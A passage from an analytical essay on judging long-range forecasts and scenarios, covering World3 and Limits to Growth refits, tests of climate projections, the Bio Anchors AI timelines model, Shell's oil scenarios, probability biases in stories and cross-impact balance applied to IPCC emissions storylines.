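The predicted date then passed. In 2023 Nebel, Kling and colleagues found in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that the growth of world industrial production had slowed but no turning point was visible yet. Population has also exceeded the standard run. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, the version of that run in the team's 1974 technical report peaks at seven billion people in 2030, but the world passed eight billion in 2022.

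These misses count against Turner's 2014 warning more than against the 1972 book, which had said that the exact timing was not meaningful. A defender can say that the world is following the same path more slowly. A scorer could express this as a pace multiplier, the speed of real events divided by the speed in the scenario. But if any delay is acceptable, the absence of a downturn can never count against the model.

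### Herrington's two closest scenarios

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data and found a different best fit. She did the work for a master's thesis at Harvard, using the 2004 version of World3, and added human welfare and ecological footprint to the variables. Of the four scenarios she compared, the one with doubled resources and the one with comprehensive technology fitted best, followed by business as usual and then the stabilized world.

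Turner never tested the scenario with doubled resources, and he used the 1972 version of the model. Nebel and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why their results disagree with his, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that the world has changed course since his studies.

Of the two scenarios that fit the data best, the one with doubled resources shows welfare no longer rising after about 2030 and collapse setting in around 2040, while the one with comprehensive technology shows a moderate decline but no collapse. Herrington explained in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that she could not tell them apart because they diverge significantly only after 2020.

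Bayes' rule shows why more data of the same kind would hardly have helped. Suppose two scenarios put some variable at 100 and 101 in 2019, and the errors in the statistics are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of exactly 100 is then 1.005 times as probable under the first scenario as under the second. Ten independent readings like that would raise the first scenario's probability from 50 to 51 percent. If the scenarios are 30 apart by 2035, a single reading that exactly matches one of them is 90 times as probable under that one as under the other. That reading would raise the matching scenario's probability from 50 to 99 percent.

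Data from before two scenarios diverge cannot show which is more accurate, however much data there is or how well it fits. Similarly, when early events in *AI 2027* come true, they don't support its later parts if people who reject those parts expected the same events.

Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, drew a stronger conclusion. She found that the data agreed closely with all four scenarios and called this "a testament to the accuracy of World3". The agreement does show that the model described the years of growth fairly well. But the modellers recalibrated World3 in 1992, so the agreement before that date is partly a result of the recalibration. And because the data fit both scenarios that end in collapse and scenarios that don't, the fit is no reason to expect a collapse.

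She also took the small gaps between the scenarios as a sign that humanity could still switch to the stabilized world, but the curves are close because they share a past, and their closeness doesn't show how hard it is to move from one to another. In one run in the 1972 book, the world waits until 2000 to adopt the stabilizing policies, and food and resource shortages still arrive before 2100.

### Refitting the model

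Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the data. They used a program to vary 35 of World3's parameters one at a time, keeping whichever value gave the lowest overall NRMSD across eight data series, with population weighted most heavily. For five of the variables, whose units didn't match the available statistics, they compared yearly growth rates instead of levels, so these scores are not comparable with Turner's.

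| Variable | Business as usual | With doubled resources | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
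| Overall | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Before any refitting, business as usual matched the data slightly better than the scenario with doubled resources, which reversed Herrington's order. Without industrial output, the scores for the other seven variables would favour doubled resources. A ranking that one variable can reverse is too fragile to support claims about which future the world is heading for.

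The refitted model improved the overall score by 18 percent and again showed overshoot and collapse, caused by resource depletion and dated between 2024 and 2030. Most peaks were higher than in business as usual. Food and population peaked a few years later, but industrial output peaked earlier. Pollution peaked about 50 years later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that peak was higher or lower. The 50-year delay applies only to pollution, although Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) report in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* that it applies to the collapse itself.

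Once the model has been refitted to the data, its agreement with the same data no longer tests it, because the parameters were chosen to produce that agreement. A test would require fitting the model to data up to 2000, for example, and checking how well it predicted the next twenty years. Unlike Bayesian comparison, the NRMSD does not penalize a model for having adjustable parameters.

Some of the new values suggest that the program fitted the data at the expense of realism. It raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 percent to 102 percent, which is impossible. It also lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116, which may reflect the choice of carbon dioxide as the proxy more than the behaviour of pollution in general. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy may explain the shifted pollution curve.

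They point out that every variant they tried, with other weights and other starting values, still collapsed. But the program could change only the numbers in World3's equations. *The Limits to Growth* had already reported in 1972 that collapse in the model was unavoidable unless people deliberately limited growth.

The paper also mentions real declines in human welfare from 2019 and in education from 2021, and a rise in the death rate in 2020. These changes fit a turning point, but they also fit the COVID-19 pandemic, which the paper links to the rise in deaths, and World3 does not represent pandemics.

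### What the critics got right

Much of the early criticism was wrong. For decades, critics wrote that the book had predicted collapse before 2000, but Turner and Herrington both show that it had not. The economists Passell, Roberts and Ross claimed in the *New York Times* in 1972 that all the simulations ended in collapse, but the book also included runs that stabilized.

The economist William Nordhaus raised objections that are harder to dismiss. In 1973 he complained that nobody had estimated the equations from data, and he later argued that the model left too little room for markets and new technology. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it or find a substitute. Forrester, who founded system dynamics, replied that Nordhaus had misread non-linear relationships and that the aim was to explore policies, not to make precise forecasts. Turner adds that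 World3's equations already reflect how economies have responded to scarcity, so the model doesn't need prices.

Turner also tested a scenario in which technology keeps extraction cheap until only about a tenth of the resources remain. Collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. This test addresses the criticism that extraction will get cheaper, but not the criticism that people will replace the resource altogether. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, quoted on the University of Leeds' *Limits To Growth* teaching page, objected to the single stock of "resources". He thought it meaningless to lump oil, which has many substitutes, with phosphate rock, which has none but is immensely abundant.

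Vermeulen and de Jongh found in 1976 that changing three industrial parameters by 10 percent greatly changed the results. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites this as evidence that the *Limits to Growth* team had to tune the model to get its published results. Turner repeated the experiment and found that the collapse was delayed rather than avoided. He also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. His first reply is better than his second, because a model can closely match decades of smooth growth even if small parameter changes greatly shift when that growth ends. Turner relied on that timing in 2014.

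Defenders' more general answer, which *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) repeats, is that most World3 runs end in collapse under many different assumptions. But these runs are not independent evidence, because any mistake in World3 about how societies respond to scarcity would affect all of them.

Both sides have also shifted between treating World3 as a forecast and treating it as an illustration. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* describes it as an exploratory model that its makers presented, and its critics attacked, as if it were predictive. Herrington says that no other twentieth-century model seems to have forecast so accurately, but defenders can't credit World3 with that success if they also say it was never meant to forecast.

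Guliyeva and colleagues believe that the later comparisons have largely overturned the early criticisms. Castro and Jacovkis (2015), in *Global models and applied mathematics*, call the objections "in general very sound", although they think giving up global models would be a mistake. The comparisons refute the charge that World3 bears no relation to reality. They don't test Nordhaus's objection about technology, because it concerns what happens when resources run short, which hadn't yet happened in the period the data cover.

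Guliyeva and colleagues describe a less gloomy refit from 2015, by Pasqualino and others, which used data for 1995 to 2012. It found that services had grown faster than the model predicted and that farms had produced more food with less damage to the land. Both changes ease the pressures behind the collapse.

Recent work has used World3 more than tested it. Guliyeva and colleagues added data centres to the model as a source of pollution, and the model's pollution levels rose. This shows that the model can include AI's environmental impact, but not that it predicts that impact correctly. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025), Ugo Bardi, a longtime defender of the 1972 study, called the results of the 2023 refit impressive. He usually describes such models as illustrations rather than predictions, but thinks they can become predictions as the future they depict gets closer. The refitted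 model puts the collapse before 2031, so industrial output and food supply over the next few years should test it far better than the previous fifty years could.

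## Climate projections and Bio Anchors tested apart from their inputs

A forecast can miss because the model misrepresents how causes produce effects, or because the forecaster put the wrong inputs into a sound model. Suppose that in a climate model the planet warms by 0.5°C for each unit of extra heating, and the modeller expects two units over the next 30 years, so the forecast is 1°C of warming. If only one unit arrives and the planet warms by 0.5°C, the forecast is double the actual warming even though the model is correct. The model is wrong if both units arrive and the planet still warms by only 0.5°C.

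Both cases have the same temperature forecast and the same outcome, but researchers can tell them apart by also measuring the heating. This would be hard to do with World3, which takes few inputs from outside. Climate models take their main inputs from outside, because future emissions depend on economics and politics, and researchers now have decades of data on both the heating and the warming.

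### Seventeen old projections of warming

Climate scientists use *forcing* to mean the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other causes give the climate, measured in watts per square metre. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) used it to test 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, 14 from papers and three from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Each comparison started when the projection appeared and ran to 2017 at the latest, so the modellers could not have tuned their models to the data.

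The first test compared each projection's rate of warming with the observed rate. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

For the second test, the team measured warming per unit of forcing, both in the projections and in the real climate:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

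TCR stands for transient climate response, the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. The formula includes 3.7 because a doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. For the real forcing, the team used 1,000 estimates based on observations. They counted only human causes, because a volcanic eruption changes forcing too suddenly for temperature to keep up. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this test.

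The counts overstate the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Uncertainty about the real forcing also widens the second test's margin of error, which may be why some projections passed it. The individual cases are more informative than the totals.

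| Projection | Warming | Skill | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell (1970) | Passes | 0.91 | Too high | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider (1971) | Too low | 0.19 | Too low | 0.42 |
| Sawyer (1972) | Passes | 0.83 | Passes | 0.83 |
| Hansen (1988), scenario A | Too high | 0.38 | Passes | 0.81 |
| Hansen (1988), scenario B | Too high | 0.48 | Passes | 0.79 |
| Hansen (1988), scenario C | Too low | 0.66 | Too high | 0.28 |

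### Hansen's 1988 projection

In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published warming projections from one climate model, which they ran with three sets of assumptions about future greenhouse gas levels. Scenario A assumed high emissions, scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and they called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Scenario B had about 54 percent more warming than the world went on to experience. But its forcing also rose 27 percent faster than the average estimate of real forcing, mainly because Hansen's team overestimated methane and halocarbons, the group of industrial gases that includes CFCs. Dividing one error by the other gives a rough idea of how much the climate model itself contributed:

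1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

So the inputs account for about half of the error, and the model still warmed about 21 percent too much for the forcing it received. Part of this excess is an artefact of comparing the models' air temperatures with observations that use water temperature at sea, which makes the models' trends look about 7 percent too high. Correcting for that leaves an excess of about 13 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

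Comparing temperatures alone would have been misleading. Scenario C matched the observed warming better than scenario B did, with a skill score of 0.66 against 0.48, but it assumed emissions cuts that never happened, so its forcing stopped rising after 2000 while the real forcing kept rising.

The second test also identifies projections that were accurate by accident. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every cause of warming except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors cancelled. Mitchell's projection has the second-highest temperature skill score of the 17 projections but fails on warming per unit of forcing. Rasool and Schneider's model fails both tests because it was far too insensitive to carbon dioxide, which better inputs would not have fixed.

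The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". That seems a fair description of the later projections. The climate models' success is also better evidence than World3's match with decades of growth, because in the early 1970s people thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the warming.

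### What the climate test leaves out

Scenario C came from the same climate model as A and B, so the physics can't be why it failed the second test. The test assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. When forcing levels off, the planet keeps warming because the oceans respond slowly, and the ratio of warming to forcing is then too high. The test therefore works only when the assumed inputs are fairly close to the real ones.

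McKitrick (2020), a critic who examined the study, points out that projected forcing comes from a submodel, which turns emissions into gas concentrations and those into watts. Only the emissions are an input from outside the science. If oceans and forests absorb more carbon dioxide than a modeller assumed, the projected concentration will be too high, and a mistake about nature will count as a mistaken input. Most of the 17 projections did overestimate future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. So the study supports the part of the models that turns forcing into warming, but doesn't test the earlier steps.

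### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, applied a similar kind of model to AI. *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) announced the model, which became known as Bio Anchors. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating when someone could afford the computing power, or compute, to train it.

One half of the model estimates how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide and weighted six answers, which she called anchors. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the median for each in arithmetic operations.

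| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
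| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The other half of the model estimates what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. Together, the two halves put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and warned in her announcement that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

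### The input that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible but that most of the model had held up. Using a 2025 review by John Crox, he compared the model's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of compute. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30 percent a year but which turned out to be about 200 percent.

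*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to Alexander, Cotra's inputs implied that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Physical compute alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as fast as she had expected effective compute to grow.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of six image-recognition models. They found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. This adjustment increased her error, but even the unadjusted figure would have been far too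 low. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room left for improvement, while there was much more room at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

A simplified calculation shows how much the error matters. Alexander puts the gap between 2020's AI and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12 / log10(g) years.

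| Inputs corrected | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

The full model gave a later date than the first row because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025. Her long-run trends combine to growth of about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the same increase takes 30 years. As Alexander says, correcting only her estimate for algorithms removes most of the error. By comparison, at the faster growth rate, making the requirement ten times larger or smaller moves the date by about one year.

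Alexander also reports that the corrected model gives 2030, but Crox got that figure by recalculating a later model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson had added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and this alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043. So about ten of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030 come from a change to the mechanism.

In the recalculation, updating the growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from cutting the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, on the assumption that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Unlike the growth rates, which are measured, the 2.5 percent figure is a judgment with little direct evidence behind it.

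### Blaming the inputs

Hausfather and colleagues could compare measured forcing with measured warming. Correcting the inputs of Bio Anchors only produces another forecast, which can't be checked against an outcome because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Alexander says that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with other forecasts is weak support, especially since some of those forecasters built on Cotra's framework. The better evidence for the mechanism is that AI improved fairly predictably as effective compute grew, though this doesn't show how much compute transformative AI requires.

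The requirement may be wrong too. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. But if algorithms become 30 percent more efficient each year, they improve by more than two orders of magnitude in 20 years, and at 200 percent by more than nine. Nearly the same estimate therefore can't be right for both 2000 and 2020.

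Critics can also dispute that algorithmic progress was an input at all. Future emissions are outside climate physics, but how fast researchers find better methods is central to any theory of AI progress. Yudkowsky had argued that Cotra's date was too late because people would look hard for new paradigms and probably find one before the 2050s. Alexander thinks no shift on that scale had happened by early 2026, although he counts letting models reason for longer before they answer, which spread from 2024, as a smaller one. On his reading, Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but the reason was faster progress within the existing paradigm. A less sympathetic reader could say that Cotra's model left out the reason progress would be fast, so its mechanism was wrong and not just a parameter.

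Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, defended Bio Anchors in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make about how transformative AI would be developed. Epoch AI similarly describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date Bio Anchors gives is a soft upper bound on arrival by any route. If it is only an upper bound, an early arrival wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. But Cotra also thought Bio Anchors gave too much probability to early dates, because regulation or other obstacles might cause delays, so the upper bound doesn't easily excuse a forecast that turns out to be too late.

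When a theory needs auxiliary assumptions to make a prediction, its defenders can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. They have less freedom to do this when the inputs are measured independently. An input chosen after a miss to make the model give the right answer doesn't support the model. Unlike the parameters of the refitted World3, Epoch AI's growth rates came from records of training runs and hardware, and nobody chose them to make Bio Anchors give 2030.

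Separating errors in a model's inputs from errors in the rest of the model doesn't improve the original forecast, which depended on both. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra for making the model overconfident by giving some of its most important inputs single values instead of ranges. Bio Anchors gave a 10 percent probability to transformative AI arriving by 2031. If it does arrive by then, and a rival forecast gave that 50 percent, the odds favouring the rival over Bio Anchors would rise fivefold, whichever part of Cotra's model was at fault.

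The method also requires a model with explicit inputs and a rule for turning them into outputs. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* has no such rule, so nobody can rerun it with better numbers. The mechanism of Bio Anchors can be tested within a decade. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will pass 10^37 operations in about 2034, exceeding the medians of five of the six anchors. If nothing transformative has happened by then, slow growth in compute will not explain why.

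## Shell's oil scenarios and the emissions scenarios of the IPCC

Many people who write scenarios say they are not forecasting. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* describes scenario planning as "explicitly not about prediction". Planners have some reason to be modest, since past long-range forecasts of American energy demand were on average nearly 75 percent too high, according to Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*.

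But if a scenario is not a forecast, it can't fail the way Turner's 2014 warning of collapse did, so readers need another way to tell a good scenario from a bad one. Defenders of scenarios usually propose judging them either by usefulness, meaning that they lead people to better decisions, or by internal consistency, meaning that their parts fit together. The usual evidence for usefulness is a set of scenarios from the oil company Shell. The best-known test of consistency concerns the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which supply some of the external inputs to climate models.

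### Shell before the oil shock

In 1972 a planning group at Shell that included Pierre Wack and Ted Newland presented senior managers with two families of scenarios. In one, the oil-producing countries restricted supply, and in the other, there was no crisis and growth continued. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that the group wrote about producers' revenues and the supply of oil, not about a war.

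Wack explained the reasoning in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Some producers, such as Saudi Arabia, earned more from oil than they could spend. Pumping more would only turn oil in the ground into money that lost value to inflation, so they had good reason to hold back. Rising demand was also using up the world's spare capacity. The growth that most of the industry expected depended on what the group called three miracles: companies would find enormous new reserves, producers would let their customers decide how fast to deplete the oil, and no war or accident would interrupt supply.

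This is the same kind of argument as Carlsmith's six premises, but aimed at the comfortable forecast instead of the alarming one. Yudkowsky's objection applies too, since growth might have continued by a route nobody had listed.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States, and by January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack claimed that the scenarios had changed how Shell's managers saw the oil market, so that they understood the crisis sooner and adjusted their investments faster than their competitors. He did not claim to have predicted the war.

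Later accounts dispute parts of this story. Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist in the 1970s, wrote *Shell scenarios: What really happened in the 1970s* (2012) because he thought published versions had got too much wrong. Wack admitted that many of the company's decision-makers had not acted on the scenarios. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who worked on Shell's later scenarios, interviewed veterans of the programme for *Living in the Futures* (2013) and put more weight on the conversations that scenarios start than on any particular success. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), sees the scenarios partly as Shell's way of influencing how others thought about the future of oil.

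Shell's planners deserve little credit for having a scenario that came true, because one family of scenarios had a supply crisis and the other did not, and together they covered nearly every possible future. The planners deserve more credit for the argument about miracles, because it committed them to the view that the conventional forecast was improbable.

Wack also wrote about "predetermined elements", which *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) defines as forces pushing towards inevitable outcomes whose timing and impact are not yet known. Calling an outcome inevitable is a forecast, and a more confident one than most forecasters would make. Regardless of what Shell called it, the most persuasive part of its work was therefore a prediction.

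Whether the scenarios helped Shell is a separate question. Answering it would require knowing what the company would have done without them.

### Fifty-two studies, one of them on performance

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluate scenario work. It found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about the benefits of scenarios, and noted that people who make these claims often cite a few classic corporate stories as proof.

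Only one of the 52 studies, by Phelps and colleagues (2001), measured how well organisations performed when they used scenarios. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But a well-run firm may both plan more carefully and earn more, so the correlation doesn't show that the scenarios raised the profits. Firms that use scenarios also differ from other firms. According to the European Environment Agency, they are mostly large companies in capital-intensive industries that plan more than ten years ahead. Comparing firms within one industry removes only some of these differences.

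Eight years later the evidence was not much better. Balarezo and Nielsen searched two databases, found 409 articles and kept the 137 that contained theory, data or a detailed case. They found too few large quantitative studies to combine the results statistically. Much of the evidence came from consultants and managers describing their own projects, and nothing in the literature justified preferring one method of building scenarios to another. They also cite surveys in which firms took up scenarios after external shocks. This makes before-and-after comparisons hard to trust, because a firm that starts planning in a crisis may recover for other reasons.

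Another test of scenarios meant to prepare people for surprises is whether they contain any. According to the European Environment Agency, an American commission reviewed 20 scenario studies of national security in 1999, two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nearly all of them extended current worries into the future. Another comparison covered 22 scenario studies. Half included a sharp break with the past, but none of the studies that relied on computer models did.

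A scenario's usefulness is a poor guide to whether it is right. The European Environment Agency notes that managers may reject a scenario that identifies a threat they cannot counter, but the threat may still be real.

### How stories change people's probabilities

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how stories affect people's judgement. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the combination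 and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

The same forecasters gave a probability of 0.36 percent to a steep rise in oil prices together with a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, but only 0.22 percent to the fall in consumption alone. Tversky and Kahneman reported both results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

No single forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one version of a question. The invasion gave one group a reason for a break in relations that the other group may not have thought of, so part of the gap could come from the second group guessing too low. Even so, the experiment shows that adding a cause to a prediction can more than triple the probability that professionals give it.

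Stories can also change what people do. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, some homeowners in Arizona heard a description of cable television while others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second, although imagining the service gave people no new information about it.

Splitting one possibility into several has a similar effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 percent. Students who instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave 22, 18 and 33 percent, which add up to 73 percent.

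Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the same problem in scenario exercises with experts. In one, experts considered the future of Canada, including whether Quebec would leave. They first judged how likely a few broad futures were, and then judged more detailed versions after thinking about how each might come about. Each future seemed more likely once they had thought it through, and the probabilities added up to more than one, which is impossible because the futures excluded one another. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and had otherwise forecast better than people with one big idea.

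Listing many separate stories raises the total probability people give them, even though listing the steps of a single story can lower the probability they give it, as Soares complained. If someone reads four detailed, mutually exclusive AI scenarios and gives each a 40 percent chance, the total is 160 percent. Scaling that back to 100 percent leaves at most 25 percent for each.

Scenarios can improve judgement too. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found in experiments that working with scenarios led business students to widen their ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that management students who had gone through a scenario exercise were less easily swayed by how a choice was worded. But according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the overall evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed.

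### Cross-impact balance on three factors

Cross-impact balance tests whether the parts of a scenario fit together, without asking anyone for probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001, and *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics. Experts choose the factors that matter and a few possible states for each. They rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for each factor. It is consistent if each factor is in the state that the others, taken together, favour most.

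The table shows a small example with invented scores. Each of the three factors can be high or low, and each number is the influence of the row's high state on the column's high state. A low state has the opposite influence, and any push towards high is an equal push away from low.

| Influence of | on high population | on high income | on high education |
|---|---|---|---|
| High population | – | −1 | −2 |
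| High income | −2 | – | +3 |
| High education | −3 | +2 | – |

A scenario with low population, high income and low education fails on all three factors. High income contributes −2 to high population and low education contributes +3, for a total of +1, so the other two factors favour a high population. The total for high income is 1 − 2 = −1, so the other two factors favour a low income. The total for high education is 2 + 3 = +5, so the mismatch is largest for education. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass on all three factors. One has low population, high income and high education. The other is a poverty trap, with high population, low income and low education.

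A researcher can also start from an inconsistent scenario and correct it step by step. Switching all three factors in the example together gives high population, low income and high education. This scenario is also inconsistent on every factor, so the next step switches them all back. If the researcher changes only the factor with the largest error, education becomes high and the scenario is consistent after one step.

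*Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the same factors, with three states each and scores from real experts. Three of the 27 combinations were consistent. When every factor changed at once, 15 of the 27 starting points led to low population, high income and high education, and the only one that ended in the poverty trap was the trap itself. When factors changed one at a time in a fixed order, six starting points ended in the trap. The scores were the same in both cases, so the counts depend on how the factors are updated and can't be read as probabilities.

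The method takes account of links between claims that are lost when someone scores the claims one by one. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five people influence one another's opinions of a statement, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. But in one of the two, everyone is indifferent, and that combination is consistent mostly because indifferent people don't influence anyone.

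A scenario can also be consistent but very unlikely. Cross-impact balance measures how well a scenario's parts support one another, but it does not account for how probable each part was to begin with.

### The IPCC's storylines

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES, 2000) grouped its scenarios into four families, each with its own storyline. The A1 family describes a fast-growing world and splits into three groups, which rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), other energy sources (A1T) or a balance of the two (A1B). A2 describes a divided world of self-reliant regions with a growing population. In B1, regions converge, while the world of B2 favours local solutions. The IPCC presented the scenarios as equally plausible.

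Experts had put the storylines together by discussion, as most groups do. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers worried about the contrast between these simple procedures and the sophisticated models that used the results. A typical cross-impact study has 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each, which gives thousands to billions of combinations, too many for a discussion group to check.

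Vanessa Schweizer tested the SRES storylines for consistency in her doctoral work and published the results with Elmar Kriegler in 2012. The storylines varied widely. Some described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable states. Schweizer concluded that they were not equally plausible as accounts of the long term. Futures with very high carbon emissions, possibly higher than any in SRES, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she varied the scores. Schweizer and Kriegler found that SRES contained too few of these futures. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) thought the technique should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

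The most informative result was that A1T, the group with the lowest emissions, became substantially more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. The story made much better sense if governments acted to bring it about, and she recommended that future scenarios include energy and emissions policies as explicit factors. Checking consistency revealed an assumption on which the whole story depended, decades before anyone could test the story by counting its correct predictions.

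The result on carbon-intensive futures has held up less well. Schweizer noted that global emissions had recently been following the highest rates the IPCC considered, which seemed to support her. But *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that the high-emission scenarios in the set that succeeded SRES assume a return to coal, which may have been somewhat credible when researchers built them but is no longer plausible. It also objects that in all of the newer scenarios "world peace breaks out".

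The two judgements are compatible. Growth, energy use and infrastructure may well support one another in a world already committed to coal, whether or not that world could still come about. The consistency score also depends on what the experts believed when they gave it, so a later steep fall in the price of solar power can make a scenario implausible without changing its score.

Rejecting scenarios for inconsistency is also a problem because real history includes periods of rapid change, when conditions don't yet fit together, and the method marks these down as unstable. A story about a fast takeoff consists almost entirely of such conditions, so a low score would not be much evidence against it. The European Environment Agency cites a related criticism by Postma and Liebl, who argue that standard scenario methods tend to exclude surprising developments as inconsistent or impossible.

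### AI panels and formal plausibility

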